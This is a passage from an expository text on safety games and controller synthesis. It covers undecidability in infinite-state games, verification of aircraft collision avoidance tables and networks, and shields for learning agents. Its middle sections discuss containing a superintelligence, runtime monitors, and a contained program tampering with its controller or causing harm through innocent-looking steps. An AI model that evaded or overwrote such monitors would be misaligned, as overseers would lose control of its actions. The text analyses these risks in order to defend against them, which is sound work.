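A controller may fail to enforce a safety property because it has no suitable move, as with the six-level tank, or because it lacks information it needs, as with the opaque cups. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes another possibility, in which the controller has the information but not enough computing power to use it. In a finite model, the controller can always do the necessary computation given enough time and memory. In a model with infinitely many states, the computation may be impossible.

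Infinite models are common. A counter without an upper limit has infinitely many states, and so does a tank whose level can be any real number, or a program that can always allocate more memory.

### Choosing your own deadline

A borrower who will never have any money must choose how many days she has to repay a loan. She can choose any whole number, and she defaults when the days run out. She can therefore avoid default for any given finite period, but not forever.

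In this safety game, the states are the start and each possible number of days left, and 0 is the bad state. The algorithm for the water tank removes the state with one day left in its first round, the state with two days left in its second, and so on. The start remains after every round because the borrower can always name a larger number. Samuel, D'Souza and Komondoor (2023), in *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games*, prove that after i rounds the set contains exactly the states from which the controller can stay safe through i moves by each side. The start meets this condition for every i, even though the borrower eventually loses from it.

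To get the right answer, we have to continue after infinitely many rounds. Those rounds remove every number, and one more removes the start. We number the rounds with *ordinals*, which continue past all the whole numbers, and rank each removed state by the ordinal of its round. As in a finite game, the environment can always answer the controller's move by lowering the rank. A decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps, so the environment wins with a positional strategy.

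The controller's half of the theorem carries over from finite games unchanged. Safety games with perfect information are therefore determined, with positional strategies for both players, however many states they have. Samuel and colleagues leave open whether their wider class of games, which includes liveness requirements, is determined. Martin's theorem seems to show that it is, since the theorem holds even if the players have infinitely many moves.

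The rounds have to continue past infinity only if the controller has infinitely many moves in some state. Suppose it has finitely many in every state, and some state survives every finite round. One of the moves there must have been safe in infinitely many rounds, and therefore in all of them, because the sets of surviving states only shrink. That move leads only to states that also survive every finite round, so the controller can keep choosing such moves forever. A computer still cannot finish the rounds if there are infinitely many, which may happen even with finitely many moves in every state.

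### A game in which nobody has a choice

A cleverer algorithm might reach the answer without going through the rounds. However, no algorithm does this for every game, and the proof needs only a very simple machine. It has two counters, each holding a whole number from 0 upwards without limit, and a finite list of numbered instructions of three kinds:

- Add 1 to a counter and go to a given instruction.
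- If a counter is 0, go to one instruction; otherwise subtract 1 from it and go to another.
- Halt.

Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that such a *two-counter machine* can simulate any computer program, if slowly.

We can turn any two-counter machine into a safety game. The state consists of the current instruction and the two counters. Each state has exactly one successor, the one the machine would move to, so neither player has a choice. The bad states are those in which the machine halts. The controller wins from the initial state if and only if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could decide who wins any safety game could therefore decide whether any program halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can.

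Samuel and colleagues use two-counter machines to show that their games are undecidable, and Neider and Markgraf (2019), in *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers*, make the same point with Turing machines. The controller in these games has perfect information and knows the rules. The machine might, for example, test the odd numbers in order and halt if it finds a perfect number, which is one equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. Determining who wins that game would settle whether an odd perfect number exists, a question that has been open for centuries.

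A computer can still confirm that the machine halts, if it does, by running it for long enough. More generally, if both players have finitely many moves in every state and a computer can list them, it can eventually identify each state from which the environment wins. No general method can do this for the states from which the controller wins, which are the ones that matter for a guarantee.

### Cinderella's buckets

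Many individual infinite games are still easy to solve. In one that researchers use as a test, Cinderella and her stepmother have five buckets in a circle, each of which can hold c units of water. Each round, the stepmother pours in one unit, divided among the buckets however she likes, and Cinderella then empties two neighbouring buckets. Cinderella loses if a bucket ever overflows.

If c is 3, she can win without looking at the buckets. She empties buckets 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5, and starts again. No bucket waits more than three rounds, so none holds more than 3 units.

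If c is 2, no fixed schedule works. Two rounds empty at most four buckets, and the stepmother can pour three units into the fifth before Cinderella gets to it. But Cinderella can win by looking at the levels. She keeps to states in which the levels, going round the circle from some bucket, are

0, 0, x, y, z, with x + z ≤ 1 and y ≤ 1.

The game starts in such a state, because all the buckets are empty. After the stepmother pours, the levels are p, q, x′, y′, z′. No level is above 2, since each bucket held at most 1 before. Since p + q + x′ + z′ ≤ 2, either q + z′ or p + x′ is at most 1. In the first case Cinderella empties the third and fourth buckets, and in the second the fourth and fifth. Either way, the levels again have the required form.

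This argument covers infinitely many states and moves in a few lines because a short formula describes the whole set of states. Neider and Markgraf call such a set a *winning set*. It contains the starting states and no bad ones, the controller can always stay in it, and the environment can never force play out of it. A winning set may be much smaller than the winning region, but it is enough to guarantee safety.

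### Methods that may never finish

Neider and Markgraf built DT-Synth, a program that learns winning sets from counterexamples. One part proposes a set, and another tests the four conditions with a solver for formulas about numbers. If a condition fails, the solver supplies a counterexample, and every later proposal has to be consistent with it.

In their example, a robot moves along an endless row of numbered cells. It starts in cell 0 and must never enter a negative cell. The controller moves it one cell left or right from even cells, and the environment does so from odd cells. The first proposal, the empty set, fails because it lacks cell 0. The second, the whole row, fails because it includes negative cells. The third, cell 0 alone, fails because the controller has to move the robot out of it. The fourth, cells 0 and 1, fails because the environment can move the robot from 1 to 2. The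 fifth, cells 0 to 2, passes every test. The full winning region contains every cell from 0 upwards, but the controller can keep the robot within these three.

DT-Synth represents its sets as *decision trees*, which sort states by a series of yes-or-no tests on their variables. If some decision tree describes a winning set, DT-Synth is guaranteed to find one eventually. Otherwise it may search forever.

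Samuel and colleagues instead run the water tank's rounds on formulas, so a single step can remove infinitely many states. If their program, GenSys-LTL, stops on a safety game, it has found the exact winning region, and in many cases it also gives a maximally permissive controller. But the program may never stop. In one of their examples, a controller can raise or lower a number by 1 and has to make it negative. It can do this from any starting number, but GenSys-LTL establishes this for numbers up to 1, then up to 2, then up to 3, and never reaches a formula that covers them all.

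*Acceleration* is a way to make that last step. If a player can always lower a number by at least 1 and only has to get it below some limit, the player will succeed from any starting value. One such argument replaces infinitely many rounds. In a safety game, the environment's goal is to reach the bad states, so acceleration helps to compute their attractor.

The argument is harder to find when the opponent can undo some of the progress. *Modular Attractor Acceleration in Infinite-State Games* (Heim and Dimitrova, 2026) gives an example with two numbers, x and y, in which a player wants to bring y down to 0. The player can lower x and, once x reaches 0, can lower y by 1. The opponent then resets x to any number. Like the borrower, the opponent chooses a new deadline each time, but it can do this only as often as y can fall. Existing tools failed on this game. Heim and Dimitrova's program solves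 it by combining a simple argument about x with another about y.

Schmuck, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Localized Attractor Computations for Infinite-State Games*, make acceleration easier by applying it to small parts of a game. They first solve a finite abstraction, a simpler model that groups states together, to find where a player may have to make progress. For example, if a robot must collect enough samples in a mine before returning to base, the program analyzes the mine separately and reuses the result in the full game.

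The table shows how many test games each program solved:

| Program | Test games | Solved | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neider and Markgraf | 12, all safety | 10 | 15 minutes |
| Samuel and colleagues | 27, including 14 safety | 26 | 15 minutes |
| Schmuck, Heim and colleagues | 33, all liveness | 26 | 30 minutes |
| Heim and Dimitrova | 239, mixed | 195 | 20 minutes |

The rows can't be compared directly because they use different games. Schmuck, Heim and colleagues designed their games to need acceleration, and of the two older programs they tested, one solved three games and the other solved one. The 239 games all came from earlier papers, and a version of Heim and Dimitrova's software without acceleration solved 113 of them.

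Whether a program can solve the Cinderella game, and how quickly, depends heavily on its method. DT-Synth solved neither version in 15 minutes, although it could have described a winning set for each. ConSynth, an older program that relies on hints from the user, solved the version with c = 3 in about 13 minutes. The hint allowed Cinderella a schedule with five states. When Neider and Markgraf allowed six, the program took 20 minutes, and with seven it found no solution in 48 hours. GenSys-LTL solved both versions in under half a second each without a hint. It also solved a water tank problem with real-valued levels in 0.3 seconds, and none of its 14 safety games took longer than 42 seconds.

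### Can anyone contain a superintelligence?

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues use the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably control a *superintelligence*, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. They assume the most favourable case, in which we can state precisely what counts as harm, and ask whether a program could then decide which other programs are safe to run.

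Suppose a checker could take any program and any input and always report correctly, in finite time, whether running the program on that input would harm humans. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world, and then harms humans. The new program does harm if and only if T halts on I, so the checker's report on it would reveal whether T halts. No algorithm can determine this for every T and I, so no such checker can exist.

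Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". Much of the argument depends on the last three words. A checker can err by admitting a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one. The theorem shows that no checker can avoid both mistakes and always give an answer, but it doesn't rule out a checker that always answers and never admits a harmful program. One such checker refuses everything. Another spends an hour looking for a proof that a program is harmless and refuses the program if it finds none.

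Linux already uses a checker of this kind. Users can load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the core of the operating system, where a faulty program could crash the machine. A verifier admits a program only if it can show that the program will finish and will use only permitted memory. Programmers sometimes have to rewrite harmless code because the verifier cannot show that it is safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but consider it unusable for a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They think we would need that generality for problems like epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which programs would be useful and does not follow from the theorem.

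Harm can be decidable even for a program that can simulate every other program. For example, a program that runs any code in isolation and can affect the outside world only by displaying "finished" is harmless on every input, provided that the message itself is harmless. The theorem applies to programs whose harmfulness depends on the outcome of an arbitrary computation. The paper assumes that a superintelligence can simulate any program and that its language includes a harmful instruction, but neither assumption shows that the superintelligence's harmfulness depends on such an outcome.

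Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard containment would be with *busy beavers*, the machines that write the most symbols before halting among all machines with a given number of states. No algorithm can identify them in general. When the paper appeared, about 40 five-state machines were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof. So people can sometimes resolve every case that matters to them even when the general problem is undecidable. But the five-state case took decades, and nobody has anything like a proof of harmlessness for a large neural network.

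The halting problem is decidable in principle for real computers because their memory is finite, but this is of little help. The number of possible states of a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 39 billion digits, so no checker could go through them all.

### Watching a program instead of predicting it

The checker in the theorem has to decide before the program runs. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider prove that such a checker can enforce exactly the policies that an algorithm can decide from the program's text. A monitor that watches the program run, or a tool that rewrites the program before it runs, can enforce others.

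One example is a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk from which the computer starts up. No checker can decide for every program whether it will ever do so, because a program might run some T first and write there only if T halts. But a monitor can enforce the rule without determining whether T halts, by letting the program run and blocking the forbidden write if the program attempts it.

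The same monitor would contain the program in Alfonseca and colleagues' proof. The program reaches its harmful instruction only if T halts, and the monitor then blocks that instruction. The monitor never interferes with a harmless run, so it achieves even the paper's strict form of containment.

This works because the harm is a single recognisable step that the monitor can prevent, which is the condition Basin, Jugé and colleagues found for enforceable policies. A capable AI system could instead do harm through a series of emails that each look innocent, or start something that nobody can stop later. The controller then has to intervene before the system leaves the winning region. If the model is infinite, there may be no algorithm that computes this region, which is another form of the halting problem.

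The controller can respond as the careful checker does, by keeping the system inside a smaller set that someone has proved is winning. It will then block some safe moves. How much this restricts the system depends on how good a set people can find and on how well their model describes the world.

### Programs that always halt

Some researchers would avoid the halting problem by admitting only programs that provably halt. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose a version of this in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned, so they argue that developers should build models from operations already proved to be aligned and guarantee that every model halts.

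Halting is easy to guarantee, for example with a timer that stops a program after a million steps. A language model's computation for each word or word fragment also halts, because it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. With a limit on the number of steps, a checker can also decide whether a program will do harm within that limit, provided the checker has a finite description of everything the program might encounter. In the worst case, the checker has to work through every possible run.

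But a program can still do harm before it halts. In Alfonseca and colleagues' construction, the harmful programs are precisely the ones that finish running T. The timer may also stop a program at a dangerous moment, as with the ventilator. A halting requirement therefore removes one obstacle to checking a program, but the developers still have to prove that its actions are safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues propose building the model from operations that have such proofs, but nobody yet knows how to build a capable general system this way.

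### A controller inside the world it controls

So far, the controller has stood outside the system, like someone playing a video game. *Embedded Agency* (Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of its world. For example, the agent is smaller than the world, so it cannot contain a complete model of it.

A controller with k bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵏ states. If the rest of the world can be in more than 2ᵏ states, at least two of them must correspond to the same memory contents, and the controller cannot tell them apart. It is then playing a game of imperfect information, even with perfect sensors. A single drop of water contains over 10²¹ molecules, far more than the number of bits in any computer's memory.

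A complete model would also have to include the controller and predict its next move. If the controller reads this prediction and then does the opposite, the prediction is wrong whatever it was. Similarly, no device could match an environment that always sent the opposite of the device's last output.

An embedded controller cannot have "full state information" if that means information about the whole world, but it may not need it. The nine-level tank was safe with a light that distinguished only two ranges of water level, and Cinderella can protect buckets of 3 units without looking at them. A small model is enough if it separates the states that require different moves, and if nothing it leaves out can cause a change that is impossible in the model.

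The second condition is hard to meet when the model leaves out the controller's own machinery. Schneider assumed that the program could not tamper with its monitor. If a contained program can reach the computer the controller runs on, the state has to include that computer's contents, and every way of altering them is a move for the environment. Once the program has overwritten the controller, the controller has no moves left, so the designer has to treat those states as bad and keep the program from reaching them, for example by running the controller on separate hardware that the program cannot change.

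## Aircraft collision avoidance: a finite grid for a continuous world

Cinderella's buckets can hold any amount of water up to their limit, but a short formula describes all the states she needs. Engineers often have no such formula for a physical system, so they divide its continuous quantities into a finite grid and compute on the grid. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did this for the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which advises pilots when another aircraft comes too close.

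### A table of advice

Large passenger and cargo aircraft have long had to carry an older system, TCAS, which predicts that nearby aircraft will continue in straight lines and assumes that pilots will follow its advice. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew followed air traffic control's instructions to descend, so both aircraft descended. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision if it had detected the problem and told the second crew to climb.

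ACAS X instead uses a probabilistic model of what pilots might do. The model is a *Markov decision process*, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities. Each step has a penalty, which is large for a near collision and small for an advisory. The states form a grid of relative altitudes, climb rates and times to closest approach.

The computation starts with the states in which the aircraft are about to meet and works backwards in time. For each earlier state and each possible advisory, it averages the penalties of the next states, weighted by their probabilities, and adds the penalty for the advisory itself. The table stores the advisory with the lowest total for each state. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, the model needs up to 10 million states, and a desktop computer can produce the table in about 10 minutes. In flight, ACAS X estimates the state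 once a second and looks up the advisory in the table.

In simulations, near collisions were 4.8% as frequent with ACAS X as with no system, and 9.0% as frequent with TCAS. ACAS X also issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS.

ACAS X minimises the average penalty, whereas the water tank's algorithm guards against every possible change in level. If a near collision is penalised 10,000 times as heavily as an alert, the table will withhold any alert that reduces the probability of a near collision by less than 1 in 10,000. This may be sensible, since pilots learn to ignore a system that alerts them constantly, but it means the table might not follow a winning strategy even where one exists.

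### Where an advisory is provably safe

*A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) compared the table with a separate model in which the aircraft move continuously. A state is bad if the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. ACAS X is the controller, and the pilot is part of the environment because ACAS X can only advise.

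The model limits what the environment can do. Horizontally, both aircraft fly in straight lines at constant speed, and the intruder (the other aircraft) also keeps a constant vertical speed. After an advisory, the pilot has a fixed time to respond and must then maintain at least a set acceleration until the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate.

Suppose the advice is to climb. Write v for the current climb rate, c for the advised one and a for the minimum acceleration. If the pilot responds at once, the lowest path that complies with the advisory has, after t seconds, a height of

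y(t) = vt + ½at² until the climb rate reaches c, and y(t) = ct − (c − v)² / 2a after that.

Any pilot who complies will be on this path or above it. The advisory is therefore safe against an intruder flying level at height h if y(t) is more than h + 100 ft whenever the aircraft are within 500 ft of each other horizontally.

For example, suppose both aircraft are level at the same height and approach head-on at 800 ft/s. ACAS X advises a climb of at least 1,500 ft per minute, or 25 ft/s, and the minimum acceleration is a quarter of gravity. The advisory is safe if the aircraft start further apart than the distance shown here:

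| The pilot | Time to gain 100 ft | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| responds at once | 5.6 s | 4,900 ft |
| flies level for 5 s, then responds | 10.6 s | 8,900 ft |
| accelerates downwards at half of gravity for 5 s, then responds | 44.7 s | 36,300 ft |

The last row covers a pilot who does nearly the opposite of what is needed. Jeannin and colleagues included such cases but acknowledge they may be unrealistic. Whether to include them matters as much here as the braking limits do for a car.

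They proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that no near collision occurs in the model as long as every advisory satisfies its condition when ACAS X issues it. This reduces a question about all future flight paths to a test of the current state. They wrote each condition in two ways. The first refers to every future time and is easier to prove correct, while the second is a set of explicit formulas that a computer can evaluate quickly. They also proved in KeYmaera X that the two are equivalent. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the same pair of formulas to show how a proof about one version of a model can carry over to another.

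### Billions of counterexamples

In an earlier paper, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues tested 4,461,600 head-on states from Run 12, the July 2014 version of the table. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's advisory did not meet the condition for safety. A different advisory would have met it in 32,782 of these states, but no advisory would have met it in the other 11,524.

The later paper tested Run 13 at every point stored in the table, a total of 648 billion combinations. This took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. It covered 16 sets of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration, which is why the table gives ranges:

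| Condition | Table's advice fails but another advisory passes | No advisory passes |
|---|---|---|
| Safe even if the advice never changes | 14.8–15.5 billion | 10.4–13.5 billion |
| Safe, or correctable by later advice | 32–899 million | 11.0–14.2 billion |

The first row covers only the 196 billion states in which no advisory was in force. The designers of ACAS X considered many of the cases counted in this row false alarms. When the aircraft are far apart, ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary. The water tank's controller does something similar when it closes the valve at level 4, since it can reopen it in time.

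Jeannin and colleagues therefore developed the second condition, which they call *safeable*. An advisory is safeable if the strongest possible second advisory would still avoid the intruder, given the lowest and highest paths the aircraft might follow under the first. They used KeYmaera X to prove that there are no near collisions as long as every advisory is safeable. They did not prove that a safeable advisory is always available when ACAS X needs the next one, a gap that the combined shields of Carr and colleagues also had.

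In one of the cases that failed the first condition, the aircraft are 4,000 ft apart and approach head-on at 200 ft/s, so they meet in 20 seconds. The intruder is 600 ft higher and descends at 25 ft/s, while the aircraft with ACAS X climbs at 33 ft/s. If both continue, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 ft above the intruder. But the table advises the pilot not to climb. A pilot who levels off immediately gains only another 68 ft and passes about 32 ft below the intruder, unless ACAS X changes its advice in time. The ACAS X team had already found this behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version.

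In a case that failed the second condition, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart and closing at only 90 ft/s. The intruder is 300 ft higher and descends faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to respond and cannot follow another advisory until 7 seconds have passed, no later advice can prevent a near collision. ACAS X could have prevented it by advising the pilot at the start to climb, or just not to descend.

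The researchers turned many of the counterexamples to the first condition into test encounters for the complete system. The system resolved many of these encounters with later advice. The researchers also built a set of short encounters from the counterexamples to the second condition and shared it with the designers for further testing.

The conditions are sufficient for safety but not always necessary, so not every counterexample is dangerous, and a collision may still be avoidable from a state where no advisory meets them. However, the model assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft and an intruder that never changes its vertical speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the second assumption by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions.

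Another limitation is that the comparison covers only the 648 billion states on the grid. ACAS X interpolates the table's scores between those states, and Jeannin and colleagues give no guarantee for the resulting advice. They call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification.

### How a grid can mislead

A small example shows what can go wrong between the points of a grid. Suppose the state is a single number that rises by 0.4 in each step. We divide the number line into cells of width 1. The first cell runs from 0 up to 1, and the second, which is bad, runs from 1 up to 2.

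A simple way to build a finite model is to follow the midpoint of each cell. The first cell's midpoint moves from 0.5 to 0.9, which is still in the first cell. In the model, a system in the first cell therefore stays there forever. But a real system that starts at 0 moves to 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.2, and reaches the bad cell on the third step.

Smaller cells would reveal this movement, but the same mistake can occur at any width. If the state rises by less than half a cell in each step, a step from the midpoint always ends in the same cell, so the model shows no movement.

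The solution is to follow every point in the cell. After one step, the points from 0 up to 1 occupy the range from 0.4 up to 1.4, which overlaps both cells. The model must therefore include moves from the first cell to itself and to the second cell. Such a model is an *over-approximation*, meaning that it allows everything the real system can do and possibly more.

In general, write q(x) for the cell that contains the real state x. A guarantee transfers from the model to the real system if every cell that contains a bad state is bad, and if for every action u that the controller may choose,

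x can move to x′ under u ⇒ the model has a move from q(x) to q(x′) under u.

Suppose the controller has a winning strategy in the model and applies it to the real system by looking up the current cell. Each real move has a counterpart in the model, so the real system's cells form a possible run of the model. That run never reaches a bad cell, so the real system never reaches a bad state. The model must include every move the real system can make, though it may also include moves that never happen. The same condition applies to a shield for a learning agent if it relies on a simplified model, and to a Petri net that represents a software agent's tools.

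*Safety-Guarantee Controller Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Roy, Tabuada and Majumdar, 2010) uses a version of this condition for systems described by differential equations. The model and the real system may differ by up to a chosen distance ε. If ε is 2 m, for instance, a controller that always keeps the modelled robot more than 2 m from every obstacle also keeps the real robot from touching one. Their program solves a safety game on the finite model, with the same kind of rounds as in the water tank example, then translates the strategy into software for the real system.

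### The price of precision

Over-approximation can make a safe system look unsafe. Suppose the state must stay between 0 and 1, and in each step the controller has to raise or lower it by 0.4. The controller can do this forever by raising the state when it is below 0.5 and lowering it otherwise. But if the whole range is a single cell, either action could lead outside it in the model, since raising 0.9 or lowering 0.1 would, so the controller has no winning strategy there.

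Dividing the cell in two solves the problem. Raising any state in the lower half puts it between 0.4 and 0.9, and lowering any state in the upper half puts it between 0.1 and 0.6. A failed computation on a coarse grid therefore does not show that the real system is unsafe, and an engineer can try again with smaller cells.

When the state has several variables, shrinking the cells quickly increases the memory and computation needed. With 100 cells in each of six dimensions, the model has 100⁶ = 10¹² states. At one byte per state, a table would need a terabyte. Halving the width of the cells in every dimension multiplies the number of states by 2⁶ = 64, and adding a seventh variable with 100 values multiplies it by 100. Even the linear-time algorithm for safety games has to process every state.

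The designers of ACAS X keep the grid smaller by spacing its points unevenly. In Run 13, the relative altitudes are 50 ft apart near zero, where small differences matter, but the last two on either side are 4,000 ft apart. *Airborne collision avoidance with three-dimensional policy* (Corteguera, 2020) notes that the method also forces designers to treat horizontal and vertical manoeuvres separately, which can make the system perform worse.

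### Neural networks in place of the table

A grid with uneven spacing still produces a large table, and certified aircraft hardware has little memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table for ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, which advises turns instead of climbs and descents. The networks are about 1,000 times smaller than the table. ACAS Xu uses 45 of them, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine ranges of time until the aircraft are at the same height. Each network has 300 neurons, takes five numbers that describe the encounter, and outputs a score for each possible advisory.

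Compressing the table into neural networks changes some of its advice. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built an open-source imitation of the vertical version, with 36.4 million states. The networks reduced 1.22 GB of data to 103 KB and gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. A proof that the table was safe would therefore not apply to the networks.

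Most early work on verifying such networks tested one output at a time, checking, for example, that the network advises a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A network could pass every such test and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because the danger depends on how the aircraft moves and what the network advises next.

Julian and Kochenderfer addressed this with over-approximation. They divided the possible states into a grid and used verification software to find every advisory the networks might give anywhere in each cell. They then computed every cell the aircraft might reach next. If no sequence of these moves led to a near collision, the system was safe within the assumed limits on how the aircraft could move. They proved safety for both a vertical and a horizontal system, although the vertical proof assumed an intruder in level flight and the horizontal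 one assumed fixed speeds for both aircraft. When they relaxed the limits on acceleration and turning far enough, they could no longer rule out a near collision.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the 45 original networks. To make the controller's task as easy as possible, they assumed perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also rounded the state to a grid before giving it to the networks, so that each cell had only one possible advisory. They then worked backwards from the near collisions to check whether any could have started with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart.

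The rounded system was unsafe under some of the conditions its designers intended it for. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found near collisions that also occur without rounding. The controller failed even though it had full information and the intruder did not react. Bak and Tran tested the networks, not the table, so the fault might lie in the compression or in the original policy.

With tighter limits on the aircraft's own speed, Bak and Tran proved that the rounded system was safe, but only at the moments they checked, once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at the highest speeds considered cover 2,400 ft in that time, and the danger zone is only 1,000 ft across, so a near collision could begin and end between two checks. Bak and Tran note that enlarging the sets of states to cover the time between checks could close this gap.

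Other methods are too cautious. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) points out that an earlier worst-case analysis of such networks flagged states as unsafe without considering whether an aircraft following the networks would ever reach them.

Researchers still use the 45 networks to compare verification software. The annual competition for such software includes them, as reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The competition sets 186 problems based on ten properties and allows 116 seconds for each problem. When researchers first attempted these problems, some took days and others never finished. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*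 (2026) instead calculates bounds on the probability that a network violates one of the properties. This work all concerns single outputs, so it does not show whether the aircraft stay apart.

Certification is also still a research problem. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) develops a method for certifying neural networks and tests it on open-source imitations of ACAS X, which it describes as proofs of concept.

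## A learning agent behind a shield

The neural networks for ACAS Xu have only 300 neurons each, and researchers still found it hard to prove that the networks keep aircraft apart. Many learned systems are far larger, and some keep changing as they learn. *Shielding* leaves such a system unverified and checks its actions instead. Engineers write a small model of only what matters for safety, then compute the model's winning region. They place a component called the shield between the system and the world. The shield lets an action through only if every result the model allows lies in the winning region.

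### A traffic light too complex to verify

The idea comes from Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, who designed shields for hardware. Their example is a traffic light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. It may respond to car sensors, pedestrian buttons, the time of day and the weather, which can make it too complicated to verify. The shield enforces just three rules:

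- The two roads never have a green light at the same time.
- Both roads have a red light when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes directly from one road to the other, without a moment when both lights are red.

A shield that always showed red on both roads would obey all three rules, but nobody could cross. Bloem and colleagues therefore also require *minimum interference*: the shield changes the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. The shield can't halt the controller, as one of Schneider's monitors would, because the lights have to show something at every moment.

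The smallest correction is not always obvious. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller then gives green to both roads. The shield can turn either the highway's light or both lights red. The controller's next output might be legal after one correction and illegal after the other. The shield therefore keeps track of both possibilities, much as a controller with partial observation does, and counts a second error only if the next output fits neither. After the first error, the shield's output may differ from the controller's for at most k consecutive steps. If another error occurs during those steps, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, which still enforces the rules but no longer minimises interference.

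Since the shield works with any controller, a manufacturer can attach it to a component from another company without seeing the source code. Bloem and colleagues suggest that it could also simplify certification, because inspectors would need to examine only the shield.

### Before or after the agent chooses

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible. A designer can penalise accidents, but the agent then has to cause some before it learns to avoid them.

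One of their examples is a 100-litre hot water tank with the same rules for its valve and water level as the village's tank. The agent has to save energy without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the level. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, for the same reason as in the village.

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. For example, in the village's nine-level tank, it is unsafe to open a free, closed valve at level 5. A preemptive shield would only let the agent choose to keep it closed. A post-posed shield would let the agent propose opening it, but would keep it closed.

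Post-posed shields also work with an agent that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer has to decide what it should learn when the shield replaces an action. The designer can penalise the action the agent proposed or give that action the reward from the replacement. With the second option, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions because it isn't penalised for them. Even with penalties, some unsafe actions may remain in the final policy, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

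### Why nobody has to understand the policy

A shielded system that starts in the winning region never reaches a bad state. The proof is the same as for the water tank's algorithm, and it doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions. The agent could be a huge neural network, a random number generator or an attacker, as long as it can affect the world only through actions that the shield checks.

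The guarantee holds from the first step of training, but only while the environment behaves as the model allows. When Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield, they count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because no controller can prepare for everything. The shield therefore satisfies an assume–guarantee specification whose assumption is that the model covers everything the environment does.

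A shield also doesn't have to interfere with learning. The agent experiences the environment and the shield together as another Markov decision process, so a learning algorithm guaranteed to find the best policy in any such process will find the best one the shield permits. This guarantee holds only if the agent can see any information the shield stores about the past, and if a post-posed shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule.

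### Four learning problems

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on four problems. In the first, a robot on a grid had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or another moving robot, and without staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. Only agents without a shield ever had negative total rewards, because they were penalized for breaking the rules. On the larger grid, only one agent found the best route. It ranked three actions at each step so that the shield could take the first safe one, and it received no penalty for corrections.

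In the second problem, a neural network learned to drive a simulated car around a block. The shield could detect only which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

The third problem was *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any divers. With the shield, the agent never broke these rules and scored about as well as it did without one. In the fourth problem, the hot water tank, agents found the best policy with or without a shield, but much sooner with one.

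Unlike Carr and colleagues' later experiments, the paper doesn't show how many violations the shields prevented, because it plots rewards without counting violations. Learning was faster on these particular problems but may not be on others. A shield may also block a high-reward action that is only rarely dangerous.

### When chance replaces the adversary

A shield guards against an adversarial environment, but most environments aren't adversarial. Even so, a controller that must avoid a violation with probability 1 can do no better in a random environment than in an adversarial one.

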